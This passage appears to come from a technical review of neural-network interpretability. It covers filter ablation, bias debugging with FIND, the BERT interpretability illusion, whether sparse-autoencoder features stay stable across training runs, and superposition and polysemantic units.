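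They measured bias with two gaps. The false-positive gap adds up how far each gender's false-positive rate is from the overall rate. Suppose a network mislabels 10% of all surgeons as nurses, but the rate is 24% for surgeons whose biographies use words like "she" and 5% for those whose biographies use words like "he". The gap is |10 − 24| + |10 − 5| = 19 percentage points, or 0.19. The false-negative gap applies the same calculation to nurses the network mislabels as surgeons.

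Workers chose "surgeon", "nurse" or "it could be either" for each filter, and were told not to treat words about gender as evidence for an occupation. The researchers disabled a filter if the majority answer didn't match its weights. One annotator then applied a stricter rule, disabling every filter whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word. The researchers repeated the experiment with a set of Twitter posts labelled as abusive or not, in which an earlier study had found that classifiers tend to treat posts about women as abusive.

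| Task | Who chose | Filters disabled | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | nobody | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| | workers | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| | one annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not | nobody | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| | workers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| | one annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

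On the biographies, disabling the filters that the workers chose reduced both gaps substantially and lowered the F1 score by 0.016. The annotator's choices reduced the gaps further with almost the same number of filters disabled, so which filters were disabled mattered more than how many. Many of the filters that the workers kept selected phrases that indicate both occupation and gender, such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". The workers were right that these phrases suggest a surgeon and a nurse, but the filters could also let gender influence the prediction.

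A word cloud cannot show how much of a filter's activation comes from the gendered word, but the slot scores that Jacovi and colleagues used could. If "his" and "her" have equal slot scores, the filter gives "his surgical expertise" and "her surgical expertise" the same activation, and the pronoun appears in the word cloud only because biographies contain many pronouns. If "his" adds 1.5 and "her" adds 0.5, the same phrase counts as stronger evidence for a surgeon when it describes a man. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues do not report this comparison, but the annotator's better results suggest that at least some of the gendered words did affect the activations.

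On the abusive posts, the workers' choices made the bias worse. The false-positive gap rose from 0.232 to 0.303, although the change in the false-negative gap was well within the variation between networks. Some filters responded to phrases that are both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the workers' answers left these filters switched on. Retraining, the last step of the method, may then have increased their influence, because it used the same biased posts and the linear layer had to rely more on the remaining filters once 12 were gone.

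The annotator's stricter rule brought both gaps slightly below their original levels, but it required disabling 18 of the 30 filters and lowered the F1 score by 0.04. Disabling a filter that mixes useful and harmful evidence removes both. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and cite Jacovi and colleagues' finding that one filter can detect several patterns.

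In a later survey, *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) wrote that FIND works better on significant problems, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on less obvious ones, such as the change from one type of product review to another. The biographies would have been a better example of success, since the workers' choices reduced bias there but increased it on the abusive posts.

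### What disabling a filter shows

If disabling a filter changes the predictions, the classifier was using it. In a network with one linear layer, the immediate effect on the category scores can be calculated from the filter's activation and weights, without an experiment. The effect of disabling a filter does not depend on whether its phrases have anything in common, so a filter that responds to two unrelated kinds of praise can be as important as one that responds to a single kind.

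Retraining the linear layer after disabling a filter tests whether the other filters can replace it. Suppose two filters both respond to "terrible" with an activation of 4, and each has a weight of 0.5 for the negative category. Together they add 4 to its score. If one is disabled, the other adds only 2, but retraining can raise its weight to 1 and restore the full 4. A drop in accuracy after retraining shows that the other filters could not replace the disabled one. If accuracy does not drop, they could, but the original classifier may still have relied heavily on the disabled filter.

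A well-known unit in a recurrent network illustrates the problem. Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of about 86 million Amazon reviews and found one unit, which they named the sentiment neuron, that was a strong predictor of whether a review was favourable. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained sentiment classifiers on the network's units with and without this one. On a set of film-review sentences, the results were:

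- 91.76% accuracy with all units
- 91.87% without the sentiment neuron
- 88.52% with the sentiment neuron alone

On three other sets of reviews, leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered performance by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also found that 100 units chosen at random usually made a better classifier than the sentiment neuron alone. Their results support their conclusion that the neuron isn't necessary for good classification. But they trained a new classifier each time, so they did not measure how much the original one depended on the neuron. The neuron's unusually large weight in the original classifier suggests that the classifier did use it.

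Overall accuracy can also hide the damage done by removing a filter. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, a 2018 study of image networks, removing one unit lowered accuracy over 365 kinds of scene from 50.6% to 50.4%, but the loss was concentrated in some of the classes. Responding to Morcos and colleagues, who had found that selective units were not especially important, the study concluded that a unit's selectivity does help to predict the damage to particular classes. FIND's results are also uneven across classes. When Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues kept only the rank C filters on Yelp, the F1 score for negative reviews fell from 0.758 to 0.681, while the score for positive reviews fell from 0.666 to 0.334.

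*Selectivity considered harmful*, a 2020 paper on image networks, suggests that studies of selectivity may disagree because they rely on removing single units. Its language examples include Donnelly and Roegiest's result and a 2019 result in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. The paper also points out that removing a unit from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a unit. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), removing selective units from image networks did more damage early in training than later.

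Not every experiment on filter weights tests single filters. Marzban and Crick, whose shuffling experiment changed all the filters in a layer at once, also ranked words by their importance to the network. For each word, they multiplied the numbers in its embedding by the matching weights in every slot of every filter, dropped the minus signs and added up the results. For a word with embedding $\mathbf{x}$, this sum can be rewritten as

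$$\text{importance} = \sum_i |x_i|\,G_i, \qquad G_i = \sum_{f}\sum_{s} |w_{f,s,i}|$$

where $w_{f,s,i}$ is the weight of filter $f$ in slot $s$ for embedding number $i$. The 32 filters affect the ranking only through the 100 totals $G_i$, so it contains no information about what any one of them detects. The ranking is still useful for choosing words. A network trained on the top 5% of words reached 84.4% accuracy, against 85.3% with all words and 64.3% with a random 5%.

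### The same test in language models

Researchers who study language models now often distinguish the information a unit encodes from the information the model uses. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's descriptions of units in GPT-2 XL were often wrong about what activates them. They also tested the descriptions by changing activations. In one task, the model completes "The capital of Canada is". They replace the activations of chosen units with those from a prompt about a different country and check whether the model then names that country's capital, as it should if the units carry the location.

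On most tasks, changing units whose descriptions mentioned the right concept altered the answer about as often as changing randomly chosen units, with numbers as the exception. Choosing units whose activations correlated with the concept worked much better, but still required changing hundreds of units. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single unit altered the model's behaviour in the expected way.

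People have had more success with the features of sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes an experiment much like FIND's test on biographies. A classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, was trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it could not learn whether gender or profession mattered. The researchers identified 67 autoencoder features that contributed to its accuracy, looked at what activated each one and which words it made more likely, and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession.

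| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The two accuracies come from a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses, where 50% accuracy on gender means the predictions are unrelated to gender. Most of the improvement came before any retraining, so this tests what the original classifier used more directly than FIND does. When the researchers tried the same procedure on the model's own units, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. Even when they used the gender labels to choose 55 units to remove, accuracy on gender fell only to 73.2%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports comparable results using a different method to find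 the features, with people again picking out the gender-related ones by hand.

The people who judged these features saw both the inputs that activated them and their effects on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows why both can be necessary. One feature in the paper is active on sentences about competition in business, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the inputs and the effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Across several language models, descriptions based on activating inputs were usually better than those based on outputs at predicting what activates a feature, and worse at predicting its effect on the model's text.

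## Does a feature keep its meaning on other text and after retraining?

Researchers usually label a feature using one trained network and one collection of text. The label may not fit the same unit on other text, and a retrained network may have no matching unit. Either problem could occur without the other.

### One unit, four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the same units of BERT on text from different sources. They ran 624,712 sentences through the network, without training it any further, and recorded the 768 numbers that its last layer produces to represent each sentence. They treated each of these numbers as a unit. The sentences came from four collections:

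- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 other passages from Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

The top examples for unit 221 changed completely between collections. On Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering dataset, they were statements that began with a date, including ones about a football stadium and the Battle of Britain. In the novels, they described a character taking out an object, such as a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each list suggests a clear label for the unit, but that label doesn't fit the other two lists.

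To find out how common this is, the researchers asked annotators whether the sentences in sets of ten had a pattern in common. Some sets were the top ten sentences for a unit, some were the top ten for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 units with random weights), and the rest were random sentences. Annotators knew which collection a set came from but not how the researchers had chosen its sentences. Two people judged each set, and a pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

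| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The sentences that activate a unit most strongly usually have something in common that random sentences lack. But random directions produced such patterns as often as single units did, so a clear pattern in a unit's top ten sentences is poor evidence that the unit itself represents a concept.

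The patterns also depended on the collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four collections, after merging descriptions with the same meaning. This average probably comes from few units, because judging 25 units on all four collections would take 100 sets and the published counts cover only 25 sets.

A larger comparison used word counts instead of annotators. For each unit, the researchers sorted the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the pairs of word and unit showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% showed it in the same direction in all four collections, so most relationships between a unit and a word held in only some of the collections. That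 1.6% is still far above chance, since four unrelated collections would almost never show the same trend by accident. The words with the most such relationships were very common ones, such as "can", "is" and "are".

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations for the illusion:

1. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's space of sentence representations. A simple linear classifier could usually tell which collection a sentence came from. The top Quora sentences for a unit can therefore be quite unlike its top sentences from novels.
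2. Sentences that are close together in this space tend to be similar in topic or form. The ten sentences furthest along any direction may be neighbours, and will then have something in common even if the direction has no meaning.
3. People see patterns that are not there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another reported 1.6.

The second explanation would account for the success of random directions. To test it, the researchers measured how much the top sentences for a direction overlapped with a top sentence's nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap score averaged 0.026 for directions with a visible pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant, but such low scores only weakly support their conclusion that the patterns come mainly from local similarity. A few unusual sentences also dominated the top-ten lists. On Quora,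 the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, although the illusion persisted when the researchers excluded them.

### The same test on a text filter

The BERT result does not directly apply to filters in a network like Kim's. A BERT unit can respond to anything in the sentence, but a filter gives "very good" the same score in a film review as in a legal contract. A filter's top phrases can therefore differ between text collections only if the collections contain different phrases.

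Such a change could still alter the label. Jacovi and colleagues' electronics filter scores the word "cm" almost as highly as "perfect". Phrases that end in "cm" may rarely reach the top of the list in customer reviews, but they could fill it in a furniture catalogue.

To test a filter, a researcher would keep its weights and threshold fixed and collect every phrase that passes the threshold, as Jacovi and colleagues did, but from several text collections. People would then describe the sets of phrases without knowing which collection they came from. As in the BERT study, some sets should contain random phrases and some should come from filters with random weights. Someone would also write a label after seeing only the phrases from the first collection, and the main result would be that label's precision and recall on the others.

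No published study appears to have measured how often a filter detects the same type of phrase in different kinds of text. The closest is *Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which trained single-layer convolutional networks on labelled reviews of one kind of product and tested them on another, for example books and beauty products. It lists the top three-word phrases for the same filters on both kinds of review, but does not measure how often a filter's two lists contain the same type of phrase.

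Their filters had also learned from unlabelled reviews of the second kind. Training penalised differences between their average activations on the two kinds of review, which encourages filters to be active on both. But the averages can match even if a filter responds to praise in book reviews and to something unrelated in beauty reviews.

He and colleagues also report that a plain network with pre-trained embeddings did reasonably well on the second kind of review without this penalty. They attribute this to the embeddings, which already relate words like "tasty" and "hilarious". This suggests that some filters respond to similar phrases in both collections, but the result is about whole networks rather than individual filters. How well a network does on other text also depends on what its filters learned, since the networks that relied on people's names in 20 Newsgroups did much worse on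 web pages.

### Retraining a text classifier

Also, no study appears to have matched the filters of one text classifier with those of a retrained copy. Similar accuracy between the two would not show that their filters are the same, since Marzban and Crick found that shuffling their filters' weights reduced accuracy only a little.

One result from image recognition suggests that a network's starting weights strongly affect which filters it learns. In *RandomOut* (2016), an image network learned almost identical filters when it started from the same random weights but was trained on different examples. When it was trained on the same examples from different starting weights, the filters were drastically different, though part of that difference may only be a change in their order.

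The nearest evidence on text comes from Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*. They trained convolutional classifiers ten times on tasks that included film reviews and news stories, each time with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. Each network had an attention layer above its filters that gave every word a weight. Accuracy on the IMDb film reviews hardly varied, averaging 89.8% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But Madhyastha and Jain report that 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds.

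That figure appears to be a Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists. Suppose we list the 20 most important words in a 100-word review for each of two networks, and the lists share 12 words. They contain 28 distinct words in total, so the distance is 1 − 12/28 = 57%, although each list has only 8 words (40%) that the other lacks. Two random lists would share about four words, for a distance of 89%. The networks' lists therefore overlap much more than chance would predict, but not enough for an explanation from one network to stand for the others.

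This does not show that the filters changed, because two networks with the same filters could have attention layers that weigh them differently. Ranking words by gradients or with LIME gave similarly unstable results, but these methods also describe the whole network.

### Filters constrained to be readable

Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, found many repeated filters in a convolutional network that takes student actions, not text, as input. The network is designed to detect students who "game" an algebra tutoring program, for example by guessing or asking for hints until the program gives the answer. Each input is a sequence of five actions, each described by yes-or-no features such as "asked for help", and each filter covers three actions.

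Training pushed every filter weight towards 0 or 1, limited the number of 1s per action and discouraged combinations that cannot occur. The network flags a sequence if at least one filter matches it exactly, so a person can read each filter as a rule.

These constraints eventually stopped the network from learning, so Pinto and Paquette trained it in 50 rounds of 200 passes through the data. After each round they saved the useful filters, then gave new random weights to empty filters and to those with a precision below 0.3. The others carried over to the next round. The number of filters shrank as follows:

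| Stage | Filters |
|---|---|
| 2,048 filters in each of 50 rounds | 102,400 |
| Precision above 0.3 | 25,981 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 1,359 |
| Filters covered by a more general one removed | 210 |
| Used in the final network | 132 |

Pinto and Paquette concluded that the network repeatedly learned many of the same filters, but they also say that the repetition arose because filters carried over between rounds. Each distinct filter was saved about 19 times on average (25,981 / 1,359), and a filter that first appeared in a random round and then never changed would be saved about 25 times. Carrying filters over could therefore produce this much repetition without the network relearning any of them.

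The constraints probably contributed too. Exact duplicates are common only because the weights are all close to 0 or 1, and the other rules further reduce the number of possible filters. Pinto and Paquette suspect that the constraints were too restrictive and made the network return to the same poor solutions. The final filters averaged 12 positive features, compared with 4.9 in patterns of the same length written by a human expert, even though one constraint was meant to keep this number low. None of the filters was identical to an expert pattern.

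The result is therefore weak evidence of stability. A better test would train the network several times from entirely new weights and compare the resulting sets of 210 filters, with and without each constraint. The filters are useful even if they are not stable. The final network's chance-corrected agreement with human labels was 0.319 on new data, close to the 0.330 for the expert's patterns.

### Units in retrained language models

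Researchers have tested this more directly in language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared units between five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. For each unit in one copy, they searched each of the other four for the unit whose activations correlated most with its own over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They averaged these four correlations, then subtracted the average they got from the same search among random mixtures of units. They called a unit universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

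Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units in the medium-sized model (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.2% in the small model. The cutoff is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, but most units clearly had no close counterpart. The universal units were usually easy to interpret. One is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that more than 80% of universal units remained universal at later stages of training, and that removing them made the model's predictions significantly worse.

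### Features of sparse autoencoders

Most later work studies sparse autoencoders. Researchers retrain only the autoencoder and keep the language model fixed, which makes the test easier to pass than if they retrained the whole network. Each autoencoder feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers compare features from two runs by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

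In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order. They paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its input weights and its output weights both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same partner. Only 42% were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the share was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

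Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for distinguishing text that activated the feature from text that didn't. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Both runs also had a feature for adverbs of frequency such as "often", with a similarity of 0.97. So a feature can have a clear meaning and still not appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose concluded that autoencoder features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

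Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs, and propose a measure that pairs the features one to one and averages the similarity of all the pairs:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{a}'_{\text{match}(i)})\right|$$

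Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in one run, and $\mathbf{a}'_{\text{match}(i)}$ is the direction of the feature matched to it in the other. On Pythia-160M, the best type of autoencoder reached 0.80.

The 0.80 is compatible with the 42% because 0.80 is an average and 42% is a share of features. If half of the features had a similarity of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a cutoff of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used a smaller autoencoder on a different part of the model and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so their 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what a typical autoencoder will show.

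They also found that rare features agreed less between runs, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. Features with similar directions usually have similar descriptions. When a language model rated how similar the descriptions of paired features were, from 1 to 10, pairs with a direction similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.28, while those below 0.12 averaged 1.71.

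Training runs can also learn different features without any of them being wrong. Song and colleagues built artificial data from 80 known features and trained an autoencoder that could learn up to 160. Each run recovered the known features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77, because several learned features could fit the same known one.

The dictionary's size also matters. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), an average of 93.3% of the features in a 15-feature autoencoder matched across five runs. Text classifiers also have few filters compared with autoencoders, but the analogy is loose because their filters are trained differently.

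In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they computed the share of the other 95 runs that had a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 0.75. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much text lowered the unstable share only to about 8%.

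The stable and unstable features also responded to different things. Substrings (pieces of words) were mentioned in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while the word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Removing unstable features damaged the language model's predictions much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency.

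Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region of the activation space. These features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered similar directions in every run. In artificial data, features confined to a two-dimensional plane reappeared about 25% of the time, while the others almost always reappeared. The researchers note that this shows a possible cause but doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

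They also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features could still score highly, but hardly any of the features were stable. Checking whether features reappear after retraining therefore revealed a problem that the description scores did not.

### Matching filters between two text classifiers

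The same methods would work on text filters. *What Does a TextCNN Learn?* (Gong and Ji, 2018) already correlated the activations of pairs of filters over all the n-grams in a dataset, but only within one network. Doing this across two networks trained from different seeds would identify each filter's closest counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues' random mixtures would provide a baseline, since the best of several hundred candidates will correlate somewhat by chance.

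If both networks use the same fixed embeddings, a researcher can also compare the filters' weights directly, because corresponding weights multiply the same embedding dimension. If training adjusts the embeddings, the dimensions may no longer match between networks, so it is safer to correlate the filters' activations.

Duplicate filters would complicate matching filters between networks. Gong and Ji's two-layer network, which sorted questions into six types, had 165 pairs of filters in the first layer and 1,254 in the second with correlations above 0.6. Pairing filters one to one could therefore leave a filter without a partner even though the other network detects the same phrases. Gerasimov and colleagues' result suggests also checking whether several filters in the other network can together reproduce a filter that has no single match.

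## Why does one feature carry several meanings, and can training prevent it?

Jacovi and colleagues' Yelp filter is polysemantic because it responds to both "am so grateful" and "go wrong bringing". A network might combine patterns because there are more useful patterns than units, or because training doesn't reward keeping them separate. These explanations suggest different remedies, but both assume that a single unit is worth interpreting. A mixture of several units might have a clearer meaning than any one of them.

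### Are single units special?

In BERT's last layer, random mixtures of units produced visible patterns as often as single units did. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found a large difference between the two in image networks. They assembled pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions. They then compared the area above the threshold with the area that each concept covers:

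$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the unit is active and the concept is present}}{\text{area where the unit is active, the concept is present, or both}}$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score exceeds 0.04. A layer's interpretability is measured by the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained to recognise scenes. They then rotated the layer's activation space at random, which turned each of its 256 units into a mixture of all the original units. A rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. When they retrained the layers above on a larger set of scenes, accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A network can therefore classify about as well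 with units that are much harder to match to concepts.

The difference from BERT arises partly because annotators judged only the ten sentences with the highest activations for BERT, whereas Network Dissection uses every picture. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the top pictures for a rotated unit consistently showed heads, but the best single unit matched heads better over the whole dataset.

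Their standard for a detector is low, however. If a unit is active on 100 positions and a concept covers 100 positions, an overlap of only eight positions gives a score of 8/192 = 0.042, which passes. Each unit also receives only its best label. The experiment therefore shows that single units are special in this network, but it doesn't show that each has only one meaning.

The type of layer matters too. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that if later layers only take weighted sums of a layer's numbers, those numbers can be rotated without changing the output, as long as the weights are adjusted to match. There is then no reason to expect a single unit to be more meaningful than a mixture of units. Applying an activation function to each unit separately removes this freedom and makes patterns more likely to align with units during training. They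 say such a layer has a privileged basis. In their account, convolutional layers have one, while word embeddings and the running sum passed between a transformer's layers do not.

In Kim's design, max-pooling gives each filter a separate role as well. Suppose that filters A and B detect different phrases, and compare a text where the phrases are far apart with one where they share a window:

| | A's activations | B's activations | Highest A, highest B | Highest A + B, highest A − B |
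|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases apart | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Phrases together | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 8, 0 |

The original filters produce the same pooled numbers for both texts, but the mixtures do not, so replacing filters with mixtures before pooling changes what the classifier computes. This makes it reasonable to interpret a single filter in Kim's network, though the filter may still have more than one meaning.

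### More patterns than units

Elhage and colleagues studied the idea that a network with too few units stores its patterns in overlapping directions, which they call superposition. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The features differed in importance, and the researchers varied how often each one was zero.

When the features were rarely zero, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon.

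The geometry shows why rare features can share space. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. If only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along the two neighbouring directions are cos 72° = 0.31, and the readings along the other two are cos 144° = −0.81. The activation function removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones but also reduces the correct reading to 0.69.

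An inactive feature gets a false reading when both its neighbours are active, since 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, this happens only 1% of the time. If each is active half the time, it happens 25% of the time, and it may be better to drop the less important features.

Superposition makes polysemantic units unavoidable. No two of the five directions are opposite each other, so at most one can be at right angles to a given unit, and each of the two units must respond to at least four of the five features. Larger spaces can fit many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues proposed that real networks take advantage of this, but cautioned that it is "very unclear" how far their results generalise.

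A polysemantic unit is also not proof of superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that two features can have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the units. For example, if a layer has two units and two perpendicular features at 45° to them, both units respond to both features, even though the layer has enough units for each feature to have its own.

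### Why text filters don't need a shortage

A text filter, which adds up word scores, can also become polysemantic simply because both kinds of phrase predict the same category. Suppose filter A detects praise and filter B detects "go wrong", each with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 for the positive category. Now replace them with one filter that has an activation of 4 on either phrase and the same weight:

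| Phrases in the review | Two filters add | One filter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Praise only | 2 | 2 |
| "Go wrong" only | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 2 |

The two designs differ only on reviews that contain both phrases, and most of these would be classified as positive either way. Training therefore does little to separate the phrases, even if the network has spare filters.

If a shortage of filters causes the mixing, adding filters should separate the phrases. If the labels cause it, adding filters may only produce duplicates, but splitting the positive category into "food", "staff" and "price" should help separate them. Jacovi and colleagues' networks had only 10 or 50 filters and two categories, so both causes could have contributed. The duplicate filters in the electronics classifier fit the label explanation, but they do not rule out a shortage elsewhere in the network.

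Image networks provide some evidence that both the number of units and the training task affect which concepts get a detector. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768, many more concepts had a detector, while accuracy changed by only about half a point. Increasing the number to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not add significantly more. The researchers suggest that either the network could not separate more concepts or doing so would not have helped with the task. The task clearly mattered in another experiment, where a network trained to add colour to grey pictures, without ever receiving colour as input, had almost no units that detect colours.

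### Filters designed to have one meaning

Lei and colleagues changed how a filter combines words. In *Molding CNNs for text*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2015) multiplied the word scores instead of adding them. Each output of their three-word filters is a weighted sum of several products:

$$z_l = \sum_i O_{il}\,(\mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_1)(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_2)(\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_3)$$

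Here $\mathbf{x}_1$, $\mathbf{x}_2$ and $\mathbf{x}_3$ are the embeddings of the three words, and training sets $\mathbf{p}_i$, $\mathbf{q}_i$, $\mathbf{r}_i$ and the weights $O_{il}$. Multiplication lets one word change the effect of another. Suppose "very" scores 1, "not" −1, "pleased" 3 and "disappointed" −3:

| Phrase | Scores added | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| very pleased | 4 | 3 |
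| very disappointed | −2 | −3 |
| not pleased | 2 | −3 |
| not disappointed | −4 | 3 |

Only the products give "not disappointed" a favourable score and "not pleased" an unfavourable one. The filters can also skip words, so they can match "not … good" in "not nearly as good", but each skipped word multiplies the score by a fixed number below one.

This network classified 50.6% of film-review sentences correctly into five grades of sentiment, compared with 47.2% for the same network with ordinary filters. The difference was smaller with two grades (87.0% against 86.2%) and on Chinese news stories (80.0% against 79.2%). Skipping words helped on its own, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from multiplication. Lei and colleagues also plotted the network's sentiment score at each word and found that it handled negation and double negation in a few example sentences.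 They did not test whether any filter had a single meaning.

A filter that multiplies its word scores instead of adding them can still have several meanings. If two phrases have positive word scores and we swap their last words, the product of the two phrases' totals stays the same, so at least one of the new phrases must pass any threshold that both original phrases passed. The same holds for filters that add. Multiplying the Yelp filter's slot scores gives 34.5 for "am so grateful", 29.6 for "go wrong bringing" and 66.6 for the nonsense phrase "go wrong grateful". Lei and colleagues' filters could avoid this by using a separate product for each kind of phrase. Such a filter would reject the nonsense phrase but still have two meanings.

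Another approach ties each filter to a category. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, trained image networks with a gate that lets a filter's activation through only for pictures from the one or few categories assigned to that filter. This targets filters that mix categories, so it would not separate the Yelp filter's two kinds of phrase, which both indicate a positive review. The method would separate kinds of phrase only where the categories are narrow enough to distinguish them.

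Jacovi and colleagues recommended accepting that a filter can have several meanings and listing them. They proposed describing a filter by its category, its threshold, and its clusters of slot scores, with each cluster's top phrases and the similar phrases that the filter rejects. This describes the Yelp filter better than a single name, although it depends on the clusters having a recognisable meaning.

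Ordinary training choices also affect how interpretable units become. Zhou and colleagues found that removing dropout from AlexNet produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but sharply reduced the number of concepts with a detector. They suspect that batch normalisation lets training rotate the activation space more easily.

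In 2024, a review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), described building networks with one meaning per unit as difficult and perhaps impractical without far more computing power. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports substantial progress on a small language model by making the layers wide and keeping only the eight highest activations. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen units from their top-activating text and then used each description to identify which of 20 new examples activated the unit:

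| Network | Score (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Wide, eight units active | 0.866 |
| Wide, any number of units active | 0.667 |
| An eighth as wide, any number active, same prediction error as the sparse network | 0.605 |

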